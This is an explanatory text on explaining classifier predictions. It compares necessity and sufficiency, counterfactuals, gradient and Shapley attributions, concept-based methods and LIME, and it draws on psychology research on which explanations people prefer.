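Whether a set of pixels counts as an explanation depends heavily on which images are considered possible. Suppose a classifier labels a brain scan "no tumour". Tumours are so rare that, in scans of the general population, almost any single pixel seems sufficient for this label, but citing that pixel explains nothing. Chockler and Halpern recommend using scans of patients with a suspected tumour, and requiring both clauses to hold with a probability very close to 1. The explanation then has to include pixels from all the likely tumour sites.

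### Which methods show which property

A counterfactual example shows necessity. Wachter and colleagues describe an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. If everything else about the applicant stays the same, the lower income was necessary for the refusal. It may not have been sufficient, since someone with the same income and fewer debts might have got the loan. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals, because the smallest change may not be the most useful. At (1, 1), function A has one counterfactual that lowers x₁ and another that lowers x₂, while every counterfactual for B has to lower both.

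Other methods look for sufficient conditions. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) searches for a rule, called an anchor, such that nearly all altered inputs that satisfy it keep the original label. "Snow is above 0.5" would be an anchor for the wolf in the toy example. *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (2019) looks for a minimal set of pixels that keeps the label when all the others are set to a background colour. This guarantee is much weaker because it covers only one way of filling in the rest of the picture.

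To reach certainty, logic-based methods translate the model into a logical formula and use a solver to prove that an explanation has no exceptions. Iser (2024), in *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery*, describes two kinds of result: a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction, and a minimal set whose values can be altered to change it. Every set of the second kind shares at least one feature with every set of the first kind, because otherwise the alteration would leave a guaranteeing set intact and the prediction would stay the same. Given all the minimal sets of one kind, one can work out all those of the other.

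| | A: both needed | B: either enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| minimal sets that guarantee the output | x₁ and x₂ together | x₁ alone; x₂ alone |
| minimal sets that can change it | x₁ alone; x₂ alone | x₁ and x₂ together |

For the cat, changing the label means disrupting all three sufficient sets, for example by covering the nose, the tail and the front paws.

### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

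Few features of a real model secure its label without exception. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, therefore define both properties as probabilities over a chosen set of inputs. For a condition c and a label y,

sufficiency = P(the label is y, given that c holds)

necessity = P(c holds, given that the label is y)

They compare these to precision and recall, the two standard measures of a search engine's results. Suppose the toy's features are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Here is how three conditions score for the label "wolf".

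| Condition | Sufficiency | Necessity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| snow above 0.2 | 0.63 | 1 |
| snow above 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| snow above 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 |

Necessity in this sense is the share of wolf predictions that the condition covers. It does not measure whether removing the snow from one photograph would change its label. Watson and colleagues can also express that question, by asking whether the absence of the condition is sufficient for a different label.

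The LENS method lists every minimal condition whose sufficiency reaches a chosen threshold, then reports how much of the outcome the whole list covers. A higher threshold leaves fewer conditions and so less coverage. In a test on 100 cases from a German credit dataset, with the threshold at 0.9, rules from the anchors method fell below the threshold in 14% of cases, while rules from LENS always met it. Iser also cites a formal analysis which found that the accuracy estimates given with anchors are unrealistically high.

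Watson and colleagues also compared LENS with SHAP on credit and spam data. For every number of features from one to nine, the best set that LENS found was more sufficient than the same number of top-ranked SHAP features. LENS searches for sufficient sets, so it was bound to do well. The result still matters to anyone who reads the top three features of a SHAP list as the three that together produced the prediction, because a different three may be more sufficient for it.

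One of their examples shows how much "sufficient" depends on the range. A network correctly classified the text "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as a negative film review. When all the other words were replaced by a blank token, "choose" alone was enough for a negative label, and so was "even". But replacing only "choose" in the full text made the label positive, so "even" was not sufficient when the remaining words were present.

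### What gradients show about the two functions

Here are the scores that the attribution methods give A and B at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline.

| Method | A: both needed | B: either enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| plain gradient | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| gradient times input | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| integrated gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

As in the two-box game, the plain gradient distinguishes the two cases. It is positive for A, where lowering either input lowers the output, and zero for B, where lowering one input changes nothing. It therefore seems to test necessity but not sufficiency. A function that outputs 1 for every input also has a gradient of (0, 0), so the map gives an input that is sufficient for the output the same score as one the model never uses.

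The zeros for B are a case of saturation, which *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes as a flattening of the model's output around the input. The inputs of B add up to 2 when 1 would be enough, so a small change to either does not change the output.

Saturation can hide necessary features too, as it did in the one-feature example from Sundararajan and colleagues. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the problem comes from the function's shape near the input, so it affects any method that uses only that region. Saturation also occurs in real networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) scaled down the pixel values of 30 ImageNet photographs and fed them to Inception, an image network. Above about 60% of full brightness, the activations in its deepest layer pointed in almost exactly the same direction as for the original photograph.

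Integrated gradients avoid the problem by averaging the slope along the whole path from the baseline. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), B rises only in the first half and A only in the second. In both cases the slope with respect to each input is 1 for half the path, so the average is 0.5 and doesn't show where the rise took place.

Shapley values lose the same information in another way. The version in *Why Groups Matter* (2024) replaces each missing feature with its baseline value. In A, the first input added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, while in B the first contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. Averaging over both orders gives each input 0.5 in both A and B.

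Equal shares therefore don't show whether removing one input would change the output, or whether an explainer should name the less usual or the more usual feature.

One extra number would separate the two cases. For a function f, the interaction between the inputs is

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

This is 1 for A, where neither input works without the other, and −1 for B, where they duplicate each other. But a picture with 10,000 pixels has about 50 million pairs of pixels, and some features combine in groups of three or more.

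### What counterfactual explanations cannot all have

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, list nine properties that one might want from a method that produces such explanations, and prove that seven combinations of them are impossible. One of these combinations bears directly on necessity. No method can guarantee all of the following:

- every prediction gets an explanation;
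- the explanation names only values that the input actually has;
- replacing all the named values changes the label, whatever the new values are.

Their example is a classifier that chooses an outing from the weather and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day, with a friend who likes reading, it picks the cinema. It would still pick the cinema if the weather were mild, if the friend liked climbing, or if the weather were mild and the friend liked skiing. So neither value is necessary in this strict sense, and nor are the two together.

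An ordinary counterfactual only has to find one change that works, such as hot weather, which would make the choice the beach. Counterfactuals of this sort exist for every prediction, and Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods produce them. (They call the new values "sufficient reasons", meaning sufficient to change the label, not to secure it.)

The impossibility is less serious than it looks, because it concerns explanations that name exact values. "It is freezing" isn't necessary for choosing the cinema, but "it isn't hot" is, because hot weather would change the choice. "Snow is 1" isn't strictly necessary for the toy model's "wolf" label, because snow at 0.9 would give the same label, but "snow is above 0.5" is. Whenever changing a single feature can change the label, some range of that feature's values is necessary in the strict sense, though the range may be hard to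 describe in a complicated model.

Amgoud and Cooper think that strictly necessary reasons, where they exist, suit people better than other counterfactuals because one short statement covers every possible change. They infer this from research on people's preference for brevity but didn't test it on users.

### How hard these explanations are to compute

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects results on how hard these explanations are to compute for different types of model. For a perceptron, which adds up weighted inputs and applies a threshold, there are fast ways to find both the nearest counterfactual and the smallest sufficient set. For a network of ReLUs, deciding whether there is a counterfactual within a given distance is NP-complete. A proposed answer is easy to check, but nobody knows a method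 that always finds one in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

Deciding whether a sufficient set of a given size exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which probably makes it harder still. Running the model once confirms a counterfactual, but confirming that a set of features is sufficient requires showing that no combination of values for the other features changes the label.

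Artelt and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a counterfactual within even an exponentially large factor of the best one. They measure quality with a formula from Wachter and colleagues that combines the size of the change to the input with the distance between the new output and the desired one. The result holds for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, sums of decision trees, and nearest-neighbor classifiers.

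These theorems cover yes-or-no features, and the question is largely open for continuous features such as pixel brightness. They also concern the worst case, and problems in practice can be much easier. Finding minimal sufficient sets for ensembles of decision trees is NP-hard, yet Iser reports that exact solvers for them run faster than anchors.

A counterfactual can also be true without being the nearest one. If a program finds that removing both snow and ears changes the label from wolf to husky, it can put the features back one at a time, keeping each restoration that leaves the label at husky, until it can restore no more. This undoes the unnecessary change to the ears, and the number of runs grows at most with the square of the number of features. The result may not be the smallest possible change, but every part of it is needed. There is no equally fast check for sufficiency, so without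 a solver one can claim at most that the label held in, say, 98% of the altered inputs tried.

### Is it worth demanding both?

Necessity alone is too weak a requirement. Oxygen was necessary for the forest fire, but naming it explains very little. Halpern and Pearl cite Gärdenfors's measure of explanatory power, which is the probability the outcome would have had given only the explanation, before anyone knew it had happened. Oxygen scores badly because it is nearly always present and fires are rare. This measure is equivalent to what Watson and colleagues call sufficiency.

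Sufficiency alone can also miss what people want to know. Miller describes Lipton's example of a beetle whose wings grow unusually long at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. Lipton argues that the temperature is a better explanation than either mutation, even when we know which mutation the beetle has, because only the temperature was necessary. But strictly requiring necessity would rule out answers that people readily give. In the experiments on causal selection, people named one of two causes even when either would have been enough.

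Necessity and sufficiency can also single out different parts of the same picture. In *SUNY*, Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023) draw one heatmap showing how far the class's probability falls when a region is removed, and another showing how much of it remains when only that region is kept. For a photograph that a network labelled "dog-sled", the sled was the most necessary region and the dog the most sufficient. These are matters of degree, because if the dog were strictly sufficient for the label, removing the sled couldn't change it. A developer would still want both maps, since the second suggests that the network might label a picture "dog-sled" when it shows a dog but no sled.

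Requiring both can make an explanation long, depending on how much the features duplicate one another. "Both inputs were needed" and "either input was enough" are complete explanations of A and B, and equally short. For the cat, a complete explanation must list three sufficient sets containing six body parts in total, and even the shortest description of what would change the label names three parts. Each further sufficient set that shares nothing with the others adds at least one more part. Chockler and Halpern note that images usually have more than one explanation, so a complete explanation of a photograph's label will often be too long to use.

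It is therefore reasonable to require that an explanation always have one of the two properties, and both only when it stays short. Which property matters more depends on the question. "Why wolf rather than husky?" calls for necessity, because the contrast criterion already requires that changing the cited features produce the foil. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model for similar inputs needs sufficiency, with a stated range of inputs over which it holds. The explanation has to make clear whether the named features are necessary, sufficient or both, and if they are one of several sufficient sets, it should mention that there are others. Otherwise someone who learns that the ears and nose made the model label a picture "cat" may cover them and be surprised that the label stays the same.

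## How simple should an explanation be, and in whose terms?

Anyone explaining a prediction has to decide how much to leave out and what words to use for the rest. A list of every set of pixels that would have been enough to produce the label might be complete, but few people would read it. Psychologists have studied how people weigh a short explanation against a more probable one, mostly using invented diseases as examples, and their results give some guidance on length.

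### Fewer causes, more explained

The philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence has seven principles for how explanations relate to what a person already believes. In Miller's summary, people more readily accept an explanation that fits their beliefs, and other things being equal, a better explanation cites fewer causes and explains more events.

Read and Marcus-Newhall tested this in 1993 with stories such as that of Cheryl, who has gained weight, feels tired and has an upset stomach. Pregnancy would explain all three symptoms, but she might instead have stopped exercising, caught mononucleosis and picked up a stomach virus. People preferred the pregnancy explanation. But Lombrozo (2007) points out in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* that they may only have been choosing the likelier one. Having three separate problems at once is usually less probable than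 having one, and the participants' own estimates implied this for every story.

To separate simplicity from probability, Lombrozo asked students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. One disease causes both symptoms, and two other diseases cause one each. When students had no information about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease. In later experiments, 144 students read how many aliens had each disease, and 108 saw the cases one screen at a time. Both groups could use this information to work out how likely an alien was to have both of the other diseases. The table shows how many still chose the single disease.

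| Odds of two diseases against one | Figures on paper | Cases on a screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 15 | 94% | 96% |
| 10 to 9 | 89% | 59% |
| 2 to 1 | 67% | 56% |
| 10 to 1 | 39% | 41% |

Lombrozo concludes that the students who read the figures acted as though the simple explanation was initially about four times as probable as its rival, then adjusted for the figures about as much as they should. According to curves fitted to the choices, students tested on paper would split evenly between the two explanations when the complex one was about five times as likely, and students tested on screen would do so when it was about three and a half times as likely.

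People seem to use simplicity largely as a substitute for a probability they haven't worked out. When the odds favored two diseases over one by 3 to 2, 61% chose the single disease if they had to do the multiplication themselves, but only 17% did if Lombrozo told them how many aliens had both. *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?* likewise found that simplicity had little or no effect on probability estimates when people knew the joint probability.

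A simple explanation can also distort what people remember. When the pair of diseases was twice as likely as the single disease, students who chose the single disease guessed that 19% of aliens had it, while the others guessed 8%. The true figure was just under 7%. Someone who accepts a short explanation of a classifier may similarly overestimate how often the feature it names occurs.

Simplicity also depends on which causes are counted. Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, compare two explanations of a patient's fatigue and weight loss. The patient might have insomnia and a poor appetite, both caused by depression, or the insomnia and poor appetite might have developed separately. The first explanation cites three causes but leaves only one unexplained, while the second cites two and leaves both unexplained. In four experiments with structures like this, people preferred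 explanations with fewer unexplained causes. This is encouraging for explanations of images, because if ten thousand pixels are bright due to snow on the ground, citing the snow leaves one unexplained cause instead of ten thousand.

### When people want more

People do not always prefer simple explanations. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports a study in which 544 adults compared one cause with two. They strongly preferred one cause when there were two independent effects to explain, modestly preferred it when the two causes jointly produced a single effect, and preferred two causes under another causal structure. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, note that simple explanations usually have a higher prior probability but often account for the evidence less well.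 According to earlier work discussed in *Explainable agency (2024)*, people sometimes prefer complexity because they want enough causes to make the effect seem inevitable. Experiments with invented diseases may also exaggerate the appeal of simplicity, since *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* notes that in natural settings, more complexity has made explanations more satisfying.

*The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations* found that even when people compare two cases, they prefer a set of causes that together suffice for the effect over the single factor that differs. This is a problem for the contrast criterion when the listener doesn't already know the shared causes, as users of a classifier often don't. If the listener does know them, naming the difference completes the set.

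Still, an explainer can't just keep adding causes until everyone is satisfied. *From Probability to Consilience (2020)* observes that adding exceptions and mechanisms can often "improve" an explanation, so fit alone is a poor way to decide when to stop.

### Four formulas for the best explanation

Computer scientists have proposed formulas for choosing the best explanation, usually defending them with their own intuitions. Pacer, Williams and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments*, compared four of these formulas with other people's judgments. All four work on a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Here, o is the observation and h is a set of hypothetical causes.

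- Most Probable Explanation settles every unknown in the way that makes p(h | o) highest.
- Most Relevant Explanation looks for causes that predict the observation better than their rivals do. It maximises p(o | h) divided by the sum of p(o | h′) over all the other hypotheses h′.
- Explanation Tree adds one cause at a time, choosing whichever is most informative about the remaining unknowns, and ranks the results by p(h | o).
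- Causal Explanation Tree adds whichever cause has the most influence on the observation, and ranks the results by how much bringing about h would raise the probability of o.

Participants learned about one of two causal systems. In the smaller system, a disease depended on a genetic risk and a vaccination. In a typical version of the larger system, a fever required two proteins. Disease A produced both, disease B produced one, and diseases C and D each produced the other. In the first experiment, 109 people wrote down the single best explanation of what had happened. In the second, 165 people rated explanations that Pacer and colleagues supplied.

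The table shows how well each model's ranking formula matched people's answers. The first experiment uses rank correlation, and the second measures the overlap between the model's top choices and each person's, with a maximum of 7 for the larger system and 3.5 for the smaller. The last row shows roughly what a random order would score.

| Model | Written, larger system | Written, smaller system | Rated, larger system | Rated, smaller system |
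| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most Probable Explanation | −0.06 | 0.32 | 5.26 | 2.64 |
| Most Relevant Explanation | 0.20 | 0.83 | 5.43 | 2.96 |
| Explanation Tree | 0.08 | 0.17 | 4.99 | 2.55 |
| Causal Explanation Tree | 0.22 | 0.93 | 5.60 | 3.00 |
| random order | 0 | 0 | 4.85 | 2.53 |

The two models that measure how well the causes account for the observation did better than the two that rank causes by probability. But on the larger system, no correlation was statistically significant, and even the best overlap score was closer to random than to perfect. One reason is that the Causal Explanation Tree gives the same score to all 38 explanations that guarantee the outcome.

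None of the four formulas explicitly gives simpler explanations a higher score, but doing so might not have helped. On the larger system, 43% of people wrote that B and C were the cause and 40% wrote A, although A was simpler and more probable. Pacer and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it.

### Probabilities or causes?

Miller lists "probabilities probably don't matter" among the main lessons for explainable AI, meaning that the most likely explanation isn't always the best one and that people find statistics unsatisfying as explanations. If a student asks why they scored 50% in an exam, hearing that most students scored about 50% doesn't help much. A reason why most students did badly would be better, and a reason why this student did badly would be better still.

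Pacer and colleagues' results support the claim about likelihood, since the formulas that ranked explanations by probability did worst, but Lombrozo's results show that the claim has limits. When two explanations were equally simple, 92% of students chose the more common disease, and clear figures persuaded most students to accept the complex explanation. Neither study tested the claim about statistics, because every option was a cause. Miller supports that claim mainly with persuasive examples, like the exam, rather than measurements.

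For a classifier, "most photographs like this one show wolves" has the same weakness as the answer about the exam, because it doesn't specify which similarities affect the model's prediction. Probabilities still have other uses, such as reporting how often the model assigns the label when a condition holds.

### Explaining as conversation

Hilton, whose work on unstated foils came up earlier, sees explanation as a kind of conversation. The explainer first works out the causes and then decides what to tell the listener, whose knowledge has a gap. Hilton argues that this second step should follow the maxims that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for cooperative conversation. In Miller's account, these are:

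- quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for;
- quantity: say as much as the listener needs, and no more;
- relation: be relevant;
- manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Slugoski and colleagues tested whether people adapt explanations to what the listener already knows. Participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight, and then explained the assault to someone else. Some believed that this person knew about George, some that the person knew about the circumstances of the fight, and some that the person knew about neither. Participants chose unusual factors that they thought the listener didn't know about.

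Naming a cause adds little to an explanation if the listener would assume it anyway. In an example from *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Charlie and Dana have both taken Bob's milk. Dana often takes Bob's food and Charlie rarely does. Bob already suspects Dana, so "Charlie and Dana took it" gives him only slightly more information than "Charlie took it".

Listeners also draw conclusions from what an explainer leaves out. If someone asks what you thought of the food and you reply that it was healthy, they will gather that you didn't enjoy it. A user who hears only that snow favoured wolf over cat may likewise conclude that the ears made no difference. If the ears did matter and the program left them out just to save space, its explanation is true but misleading.

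### Where the evidence is, and what it is

Many image networks take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so a full gradient map contains 50,176 numbers. People looking at the map see a few bright patches rather than individual numbers, so it may be simple enough in practice. The bigger problem is that a bright patch marks a place without showing whether its colour, texture or shape mattered.

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* gives the example of a short circuit that caused a fire and was also the most noteworthy event of the year. "The short circuit caused the fire" is a good explanation, but "the most noteworthy event of the year caused the fire" is a poor one, even though both refer to the same event. A bright patch on a heatmap is like the second explanation because it points to the cause without describing it in a way that shows why it had that effect.

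Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, show the difference with a network that classifies photographs of celebrities as young or old. For one man classified as young, Grad-CAM highlighted the chin, and for one woman, it highlighted the area around the eyes. Neither map shows what about the chin or the eyes made the network classify the person as young.

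Their alternative explains the network in terms of concepts such as grey hair and glasses. It needs a causal model of how the concepts affect one another (age makes grey hair more likely, for example) and an image generator that can change a concept in a photograph. To test the effect of grey hair, the generator redraws the photograph with grey hair, and the network classifies the new version. Adding grey hair changed the label to old in 32% of cases among people who didn't already have it and whom the network had classified as young. Adding glasses did so in 0.2%. Grey hair had a larger effect for men (58%) than for women (18%), which a developer might want to investigate.

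Bjøru and colleagues call these figures probabilities of sufficiency because they measure how often the change was enough to alter the label. In the terms used earlier, they indicate whether the original hair colour was necessary. The figures also depend on the generator. Its grey-haired images were relatively poor, and it could make someone look slightly older while changing something else, so the label may not have changed because of the hair alone.

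### A method that finds its own concepts

Bjøru and colleagues relied on a dataset with human labels for each concept. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) automates this step and combines concepts with a heatmap. A language model generates visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a segmentation program finds them in photographs. For each concept, the method averages the network's activations for image segments that show it and subtracts the average for segments that show other concepts. This difference is a direction inside the network that represents the concept, and the method uses it to locate the concept in a new photograph.

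To measure how much concept k matters for a photograph x, ConEx blanks out the region where it found the concept and computes

(p(x) − p(x without k)) / p(x)

where p is the probability of the predicted class. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) The final map adds up the maps for the individual concepts, weighted by these scores.

In a study with 58 people, each participant saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and chose which of five sets of example images showed the same concept. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% for ACE and 34% for MCD, two older concept methods. Guessing would give 20%. People can therefore recognise ConEx's concepts more easily, but the study doesn't show that concepts work better than an ordinary heatmap, which it didn't include, or that participants understood the network any better.

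### Whose concepts?

An explanation can use a concept that is clear to people but plays no part in the model. It can also leave out a concept that the model relies on, which is harder to notice. For example, if someone explains the badly trained wolf classifier using only ears, snout and fur, then snow, which the classifier relies on, will never appear in an explanation.

Both methods run this risk. Bjøru and colleagues chose the concepts that correlated most strongly with being young, though they warn against choosing concepts based on expectations about what ought to guide the model. If their network had used the background of the photograph, their explanations could not have included it. Elisha and colleagues warn that the language model may pass on its own biases. ConEx also filters concepts partly by how well they cover the object in the picture, which makes it less likely to keep concepts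 from the background. A faithful explanation has to include any spurious correlation the model relies on, but the paper presents excluding spurious correlations as an advantage.

A partial safeguard is to blank out all the named concepts together. If the class's probability hardly drops, the vocabulary is probably missing something important. For the wolf classifier, removing the ears, snout and fur would leave the label unchanged.

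Even "snow", the word a person looking at the photograph would naturally use, may be wrong. The real wolf classifier responded to light backgrounds, so "a light area at the bottom" is closer to what it used.

### Explanations that are hard to vary

*From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to choose between such descriptions. It defines an explanation as a hypothesis, in ordinary language, that predicts the model's output. On this view, a Grad-CAM map is a measurement that can suggest or test an explanation but isn't one itself. A good explanation must be open to criticism, which here means an experiment could prove it wrong. It must also be hard to vary, so that changing its details would spoil its predictions, and its credibility must not depend on who proposed it.

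Their example is a classifier trained on photographs of cows in meadows and camels in deserts. It does well on similar photographs but fails on a new set. The explanation is that it distinguishes meadows from deserts rather than cows from camels. Anyone can test this with a photograph of a camel in a meadow. The explanation is also hard to vary, because replacing "meadow" with "airplane" would make its predictions wrong.

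"Airplane" is an easy alternative to rule out, though. A better test would replace "meadow" with "green background" and find photographs for which the two explanations imply different predictions, such as a cow in front of a green wall. Similarly, a photograph of a husky on a pale beach can distinguish between "snow" and "a light area at the bottom".

Schirris and colleagues applied their ideas to a network that estimates the risk from colorectal cancer using tissue images. They started with a detailed explanation based on earlier analyses, then moved a window across the tissue to see how the network's score changed. The explanation implied that immune cells lower the score, but in one place the score rose as more of them came into view. Healthy glands also raised the score, contrary to the explanation.

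They then had a language model, GPT-4o, describe 132 patches of tissue and use an explanation to predict whether the network would rate each one as high or low risk. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Accuracy was 0.62 with the detailed explanation, and the same with a crude one whose only content was that tumour cells raise the risk score and immune cells lower it. On the 29 patches with the most extreme risk scores, accuracy was 0.79 with the detailed explanation and 0.77 with the crude one. With an irrelevant explanation about cows and camels, it was 0.55 on the full set.

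The extra detail therefore added almost nothing, at least in a test that divided patches only into high and low risk. A finer test might have shown a benefit. As the detailed explanation predicted, the score rose from 6 to 11 when fat cells appeared among the tumour cells, but a reader using either explanation would have called these patches high-risk. There is little reason to include a detail until a test shows that it improves predictions.

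### The simplicity criterion

An explanation should leave as few causes unexplained as its question allows, and omit what its reader already knows. Its terms should be familiar to the reader and hard to vary, meaning that replacing one with a similar term would make the explanation worse at predicting the model's behavior. The last requirement is a reason to prefer "a light area at the bottom" to "snow", even though "snow" is shorter and more natural.

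Merging many features into one concept shortens an explanation and loses little if the model treats those features alike. Leaving out features that contributed to the prediction also shortens it, but always loses information, so simplicity then conflicts with completeness.

Kulesza and colleagues studied this conflict with a program that recommended songs. Miller reports that people understood the program best when its explanations were both correct and complete, but these took more effort. Complete explanations with some errors improved understanding more than correct ones with gaps, but also reduced trust. This is a reason to take gaps seriously, but it doesn't justify adding errors when someone has to rely on the classifier.

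A better compromise is to report how much the explanation leaves out. In the toy classifier, wolf beats cat by 4 points at (1, 1, 1), of which snow contributes 3 and ears 1. "Mainly snow, which accounts for three quarters of the gap" is short, and the reader can tell that it is incomplete. But if a thousand features contributed equally, any three would account for only 0.3% of the gap. No short list of features would then explain the prediction, so the explainer would have to find a concept that combines them or admit that there is no simple explanation in terms of the individual features.

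## Does a simple local model explain better than a gradient map?

If no short list of a network's own input features explains a prediction, an explainer can fit a simple model, called a local surrogate, to larger features. These can be whole words or patches of a photograph, whereas a plain gradient has one entry for every number the network takes in. LIME, the best-known method of this kind, also lets the explainer choose which output to explain and how many features to name.

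### LIME step by step

Ribeiro and colleagues explain one prediction as follows:

1. Choose readable features. For a text these are its words, and for a photograph they are patches of similar, adjoining pixels called superpixels.
2. Make altered copies of the input by switching off random sets of these features, for example by greying out patches.
3. Run the model on each copy and record its output.
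4. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the recorded outputs, using at most K features.
6. Present the coefficients as the explanation.

The fit minimises

Σ π(z) × ( f(z) − g(z′) )², with at most K nonzero coefficients in g

π(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

Here z is an altered copy of the input x, and z′ is the list of ones and zeros recording which features are still on. The original model is f, the surrogate is g, D is a distance, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a kind of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then refits the coefficients of those K features.

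Limiting the number of features is a crude form of causal selection, because it favours features with large effects and ignores how normal they are. The user also fixes the number of features, K, in advance, so LIME returns K features even when no short list would explain the prediction.

The readable features also limit what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". Switching patches on and off can't explain that label, because the sepia tone covers the whole image.

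### A fit to the toy classifier

The toy classifier has three features, so we can query all eight combinations instead of sampling them. For the photograph (1, 1, 1), we fit the wolf logit minus the husky logit, where D² is the number of features switched off and σ is 1.

| Ears | Snow | Fur | Wolf minus husky | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
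| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.05 |

With these weights, each coefficient is the average score with the feature on minus the average score with it off. For snow, this is 1 − (−1) = 2. For ears and fur, the two averages are equal, so their coefficients are 0. The surrogate is −1 + 2 × snow, which fits all eight rows exactly. Integrated gradients also assigned 2 to snow and 0 to the other features for this score.

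The explainer sets the foil by choosing which output to fit. Fitting the wolf logit gives (2, 3, 2), which has the same fault as the gradient map of that logit. The published version of LIME fits the probability of one class at a time. For wolf, this gives about 0.02 for ears, 0.48 for snow and 0 for fur. Fur cancels out, but the foil is all the other classes together.

A user who wants to know why the classifier chose wolf over husky needs an explanation of the difference between the two classes' scores. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) shows that LIME's explanation is linear in the model. Subtracting the husky coefficients from the wolf coefficients therefore gives the same result as fitting LIME to the difference directly, as long as neither fit has dropped any features.

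Explaining each class separately can mislead even on real photographs. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the Inception network gave a picture of an acoustic guitar a probability of 0.32 for "electric guitar" and 0.24 for "acoustic guitar". They attribute the mistake to the fretboard. But acoustic guitars have fretboards too, so the fretboard may explain why the network classified the picture as a guitar without explaining why it ranked "electric" above "acoustic".

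### How wide should the neighbourhood be?

The width σ doesn't affect LIME's coefficients for the toy's wolf-minus-husky score, because that score is linear. It does affect them for the functions A and B from the discussion of necessity, where A outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and B outputs 1 if either is. A copy with one input switched off has weight w = exp(−1/σ²), and LIME gives each input a coefficient of 1/(1 + w) in A and w/(1 + w) in B.

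| Width σ | Weight with one input off | Each coefficient in A | Each coefficient in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| unlimited | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The narrow fit is close to the plain gradient, which gave (1, 1) for A and (0, 0) for B. The widest fit matches integrated gradients and Shapley values, and no longer distinguishes the two functions. Each set of coefficients is correct for its own neighbourhood, but someone who sees only the coefficients can't tell which neighbourhood they describe. *Explaining Black Box Algorithms* (Watson, 2021) reproduces a figure from Wachter and colleagues in which straight lines fitted around one point on a curve have very different slopes depending on the range.

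The surrogate can also be wrong about the very input it is meant to explain. At (1, 1), the widest fit predicts 0.75 for A, whose real output is 1. Over the four combinations, the fit has an R² of two thirds, meaning it reproduces two thirds of the variation in A's outputs. An explainer should report R² alongside the coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME can estimate its own faithfulness and show the estimate to the user, but they left this for future work. The estimate should come from samples that weren't used in the fit. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, observe that implementations of LIME don't seem to hold any back, so the surrogate may fit a few samples too closely.

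### What LIME recovers from a linear model

If the model is itself linear, a good surrogate should recover its weights. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what LIME recovers from tables of numbers. For such data, LIME divides each feature's range into bins, four by default. The readable feature is whether a sample falls into the same bin as the input. If the model is f(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + b, their formula for the coefficient of feature j simplifies to

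βⱼ = aⱼ × ( average of xⱼ inside the input's bin − average of xⱼ outside it )

where the averages give more weight to samples near the input. Since aⱼ is the derivative, LIME's coefficient is the derivative times a factor, and a feature that the model ignores gets zero. However, the factor differs between features and changes with the width.

They tried this on f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other features that had no effect. At a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two features matter equally. At a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation because the averages inside and outside its bin happened to be equal. The plain gradient is (10, −10) at every input, so it is clearly the better explanation for this model.

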